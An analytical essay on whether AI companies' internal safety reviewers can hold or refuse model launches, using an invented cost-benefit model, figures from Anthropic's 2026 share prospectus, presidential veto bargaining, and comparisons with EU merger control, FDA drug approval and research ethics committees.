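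Meanwhile, a successful jailbreak gives an attacker more capability than it used to. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, had broken through a simulated company network in just over five hours without human help. AISI had spent five months building the test, its hardest yet, and the model solved it the first time AISI ran it. The network had no human defenders, but AISI still considered the result a lower bound on what the model can do. If a jailbreak takes as long to find as it did a year ago but gives access to a much more capable model, the residual risk has gone up. To keep the risk constant, a company has to make its safeguards harder to break with every generation of models. Anthropic said it was trying to do this when it held back its newest models in November.

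## Whether a reviewer with full authority would also rarely refuse

Suppose a company gave one reviewer the power to stop any launch, and she cared as much about strangers a model might harm as about the company. She would probably still cancel few models. A model with good safeguards is usually worth more than no model, and developers who knew about her power would fix most problems before she saw them. But she would delay some launches much longer than the company would like.

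### A small decision model

The numbers in this example are invented. Releasing a new AI model would bring a benefit, B, of 100, counting both the company's earnings and the value to its customers. Without safeguards, the expected harm, R, is 300. (Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added together.) Safeguards cost 5, called c, and remove a share of the harm, called e. A release with safeguards is therefore worth:

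B − c − (1 − e)R

The release is worth 100 − 5 − 30 = 65 if the safeguards remove 90 percent of the harm, but 100 − 5 − 150 = −55 if they remove only half. Cancelling is worth 0, so the reviewer should allow the release in the first case and refuse it in the second.

She can also hold the model while engineers improve the safeguards. If a hold reduces the payoff by 30 but raises e from 0.5 to 0.9, holding is worth 65 − 30 = 35, which is better than cancelling and much better than releasing the model immediately.

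Now suppose the developer bears only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, while the public bears the rest. For simplicity, assume the developer still counts the whole benefit.

| Choice | Value to everyone | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 0 | 0 |
| Release without safeguards | −200 | 40 |
| Release at once with safeguards that remove half the harm | −55 | 65 |
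| Hold, then release with safeguards that remove 90 percent | 35 | 59 |

The developer gets 65 from releasing at once and 59 from holding, so it releases. It adds safeguards voluntarily because even weak ones raise its payoff from 40 to 65. An outsider would see a company that tested its model, added a classifier and launched on time, even though the launch did more harm than good.

The reviewer and the developer both want safeguards and neither wants to cancel the model, but they disagree about whether to wait. The number of models a company cancels is therefore a poor measure of its bias, and the length of its delays is a better one.

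The power to hold a model is also worth more to the reviewer than the power to cancel it. If she could only say yes or no, she would have to accept any safeguards that removed more than about 68 percent of the harm, since the release would then be worth more than 0. If she can hold the model until e reaches 0.9, that option is worth 35, so she can insist on safeguards that remove at least 80 percent of the harm.

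She should cancel the launch if a hold would cost too much or improve the safeguards too little, which in this example means a cost above 65 or an e below about 0.78. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been such a case, because its faults were in the model itself and OpenAI had a successor on the way.

The result also depends heavily on R. If the expected harm were 3,000 instead of 300, safeguards that removed 90 percent of it would leave 300, three times the benefit. They would have to remove almost 97 percent to make a release worthwhile, so a reviewer with full authority might refuse often. People who want to ban the most powerful models usually think the harm is that large, so they could accept every step of this calculation and still reject the conclusion that refusals should be rare.

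Uncertainty is another reason to wait. Suppose the safeguards are equally likely to remove 50 or 90 percent of the harm, and a test would show which but reduce the value of the outcome by 10. Releasing without the test is worth 5 on average. Testing first is worth 40 on average, after subtracting that 10, because the reviewer can release the model if the safeguards are good and hold it if they are weak. The developer gains nothing from the test because it would release the model either way. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic launched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 before the UK AI Security Institute had finished its work, though both companies also had favourable results from other testers.

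### What a delay costs Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus gives some idea of how large B is. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company considers releasing increasingly capable models essential to attracting customers and growing revenue. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of the company's latest quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old. Azhar (2026) gives the same share in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* and concludes that new models seem to be the key to growth.

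If Anthropic stopped releasing models for six months, it would lose the extra revenue that the new models would have brought in. These figures don't mean that it would lose 80 percent of its revenue, because customers would keep using the old models, at least until a competitor offered something better.

The quarterly results allow a rough estimate of that loss. Anthropic's revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a delay had pushed all of that growth back six weeks, third-quarter revenue would have been about $2.5 billion, or 15 percent, lower. The estimate is probably too high for a single delayed model, since some of the growth came from new customers for existing products, but it leaves out customers who switch to a competitor during the delay and don't come back.

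Falling behind may already have hurt Anthropic, whose quarterly growth slowed from 145 percent to 45 percent in the third quarter. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to its models being weaker than competitors' and expects the popular Claude Opus 5.5 to reverse it. Summer may also be a slow season, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for the company's products is nearing its limit. If so, faster launches would help less.

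Commercial pressure affected Anthropic's plans while its chief executive was arguing for caution. On September 19, a week after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum from GPT-6 Astra. The report, which relied on three unnamed sources, doesn't show that Anthropic shortened a safety review, but a reviewer's request for another month would have been hard to grant at that point.

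A delay is also expensive because it reduces Anthropic's revenue more than its costs. By the end of September, the company had committed to spending about $895 billion over the coming years, almost all of it on computing. It must pay much of this whether or not it uses the capacity, while about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 depended on how much customers used Claude. During a delay, however, Anthropic could use some of the idle computers for research.

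On the other hand, Anthropic can afford to wait. Mowshowitz points out that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The estimated loss from a six-week delay is less than 2 percent of that. Delays reduce Anthropic's revenue and may let competitors overtake it, but a delay of a few weeks wouldn't threaten its survival.

The prospectus also has evidence on c, the cost of safeguards. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. The company keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, so faster enforcement would reduce its revenue. Many of them may have done nothing dangerous, since the figure includes purely commercial violations. Safeguards can also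 drive away honest customers. Mowshowitz lists the data-retention rules for Claude Fable 5 among the company's problems that quarter.

Nobody knows what share of the harm Anthropic counts when it makes these choices. It has commercial reasons to count some of it. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that poor management of AI safety risks could damage its brand and finances. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company also has a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly.

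But the duty to balance these interests doesn't specify how much weight directors should give each one. The company's seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can't easily replace the leadership, whether it delays a launch out of caution or goes ahead despite safety concerns.

### How long each would wait

If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, time on the market is valuable. Suppose the benefit of 100 in the invented example is spread evenly over 26 weeks and the model's successor arrives on schedule. Each week of delay then reduces the benefit by about 3.8, so the hold that reduced it by 30 lasts about eight weeks.

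To raise e from 0.5 to 0.9, the developer would accept a cost of up to 24, its share of the harm avoided, which equals about six weeks of delay. The reviewer would accept a cost of up to 65, or about 17 weeks, before cancelling became the better choice. If each week cost half as much, perhaps because customers kept paying for an older model in the meantime, both time limits would double, but the reviewer would still wait almost three times as long as the developer.

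A hold of two or three weeks, such as OpenAI's three-week delay of its open-weight model, is weak evidence that a company gives much weight to harm to outsiders, since a fairly selfish developer would accept it. Anthropic's holds of about four months on its Mythos-class models in 2026 and roughly six months on the first Claude in 2022 are better evidence. However, a shortage of computing capacity may have made the Mythos hold cheaper.

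The length of a hold also depends on how hard the problem is to fix. If engineers can repair a classifier in ten days, a careful reviewer has no reason to demand four months. The most revealing cases are those where the company launched with a known problem and more time would have helped. GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched with an unexplained reporting fault, is one example.

### Why a strong veto is seldom used

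In *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937), the political scientist Carl Friedrich described the rule of anticipated reactions. People often adjust their behaviour to avoid objections from someone more powerful, so the powerful person gets what she wants without giving an order. An observer who looked only for orders would conclude that she had no influence.

Charles Cameron studied a similar problem in *Veto Bargaining* (2000), a book about American presidents. Between 1945 and 1992, Congress sent more than 17,000 public bills to presidents, who vetoed fewer than 3 percent. Yet the threat of a veto changed many bills before they reached the president. In the simplest version of the theory, Congress knows exactly what the president will accept and passes a bill that barely meets that standard. The president then never vetoes anything, although the threat of a veto has changed every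 bill he would otherwise have rejected.

A developer can treat a strong reviewer in the same way. Suppose that, months before launch, the developer in the invented example could raise e from 0.5 to 0.9 at an extra cost of 27. Early repairs cost a little less than a hold because they don't delay the launch.

| | Reviewer can hold the launch | Reviewer can only advise |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's payoff from early repairs | 62 | 62 |
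| Developer's payoff without them | 59, after a hold | 65, after an immediate launch |
| What the developer does | Makes the repairs | Skips them |
| What outsiders see | A launch on time with added safeguards | A launch on time with added safeguards |
| Harm that remains | 30 | 150 |

In the first case, the developer makes the repairs because it knows the reviewer would otherwise hold the launch. In the second, the developer knows the reviewer can't stop the launch. Neither reviewer refuses anything, and the public record looks the same, but the second launch leaves five times as much harm.

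Anthropic and OpenAI start work on safeguards early, which fits the first case, but a developer might also do this for its own reasons. If the early repairs in the example cost 20 instead of 27, the developer would make them even if the reviewer could only advise, because its own share of the avoided harm is 24. Early preparation shows only that a company expected to need safeguards, not that anyone could have forced it to build them.

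The threat of a veto also has limits, because a developer that knows exactly what the reviewer will accept has no reason to offer more. If she would accept safeguards that removed 80 percent of the harm, the developer may stop at 81 percent even when 90 percent was possible. A veto prevents the worst launches but leaves many choices to the developer. The reviewer can get more by asking for better safeguards early, when they are easier to add, or by keeping the developer unsure of exactly what she would accept.

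In Cameron's theory, vetoes happen mainly because Congress is unsure what the president will accept. A president may also veto a bill to win concessions or to show that he is harder to please than Congress had thought. Congress often passes a revised bill after a veto. Vetoes were much more common when the stakes were high and the two sides disagreed. When the president's opponents controlled Congress, presidents vetoed about one in five landmark bills.

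By the same reasoning, a strong safety reviewer should sometimes refuse a launch, especially when her standards are new or models develop unexpected faults. OpenAI's refusal to launch GPT-6.1 Astra fits this well. Its developers had apparently expected an October launch, but the tests found a problem they hadn't fixed, and the company returned with a different version.

A record without any refusals would be suspicious only if it were very long. Suppose a strong reviewer refuses one launch in 20 because developers misjudged what the reviewer would accept. The chance of seeing no refusals in 17 launches is still 42 percent, and it would take about 90 launches to bring the chance below 1 percent. No AI company has had nearly that many launches of frontier models under a safety framework, so we can't tell from the rarity of refusals so far whether reviewers have a veto.

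### Refusal rates in other fields

Reviewers in merger control, drug approval and research ethics can all refuse, but they do so at very different rates. When the European Commission blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom in February 2019, it said it had approved more than 3,000 mergers in ten years and blocked nine. The other merger figures in the table are approximate shares from the Commission's published statistics.

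The drug figures come mostly from Sacks and colleagues (2014), who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and examined 302 new drug applications submitted from 2000 to 2012. For research ethics, the table shows the usual pattern in Britain, where committees under the Health Research Authority review medical studies.

| | EU mergers | New drugs in the US | British research ethics committees |
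|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | About 93% without conditions | 50% at the first attempt, 74% eventually | A minority at the first review |
| Approved with conditions | About 5% | 9 of 55 new drugs approved in 2023 had accelerated approval, which usually requires further trials | Most applicants must answer questions or make changes first |
| Withdrawn | About 2% | Included in the 26% never approved during the study | Few |
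| Refused | About 0.3% | 50% at the first attempt | Fewer than one in ten |

The Commission rarely refuses a merger, though it has the legal power to do so and is independent of the companies. Most of the deals it reviews raise no serious competition problem. When one does, the Commission can often approve it on condition that the companies sell a factory or a brand, much as an AI company can add a classifier to a model and still launch it. Companies also withdraw some deals they expect it to block, so the official count of refusals understates its influence.

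The FDA has full authority to refuse new drugs, and it often does. It turned down half of them at the first attempt, 151 in all. Of those, 71 later won approval, after a median delay of 435 days. Few known safety delays for AI models have lasted even half that long. The FDA refuses many applications even though drug companies try to anticipate its objections and drop many candidates before applying. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

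Part of the difference is that a drug company has to prove both that its product works and that it is acceptably safe. Many applications fail because the trials were too weak or used the wrong dose. An AI developer doesn't have to prove to a safety reviewer that its model is useful, since customers will find that out themselves. But many of the FDA's first refusals are effectively holds, because the company can run another trial and apply again. A reviewer with full authority over AI models might also refuse few models permanently but delay many for a long time.

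Research ethics committees also spend most of their time fixing problems in proposed studies. They may ask researchers to explain a risk more clearly to participants, exclude vulnerable people or collect less personal data. Like added safeguards, these changes let the project go ahead in a safer form.

We can learn little about AI companies from refusal rates alone because the rates depend so much on what is counted. Adding one cancellation to GovAI's list of 375 releases would give a rate just below 0.3 percent, about the same as the Commission's, but the rate among frontier models alone would be several times higher.

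The comparison also has a more basic flaw, which is that the people who approve an AI launch usually work for the company that will sell the model. The Commission doesn't profit from the mergers it approves, and the FDA's staff don't own shares in the companies whose drugs they review. Even if the Commission approves nearly every merger, its officials aren't doing so because they need the revenue, but a high approval rate at an AI company might have that explanation.

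Outsiders can also challenge many of these reviewers openly. Companies can take the Commission to court. In 2020 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's ban on a merger of two British mobile phone networks, though a higher court set that judgment aside in 2023. The FDA often asks outside experts to discuss difficult drugs in public meetings, although it kept most of its refusal letters confidential until 2025. British researchers can appeal against an ethics committee's decision. An AI company's internal recommendation normally stays private, so reviewers who wanted to refuse and customers who thought the model unsafe cannot challenge the decision in these ways.

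American research ethics boards are the closest parallel to a company's own reviewers, because many belong to the university or hospital that wants to do the research. They usually meet in private, and a board that rejects too many studies may annoy its institution. But federal rules bar members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflict of interest and require at least one member from outside the institution. If the board refuses to approve a study covered by the rules, the institution's leaders cannot approve it.
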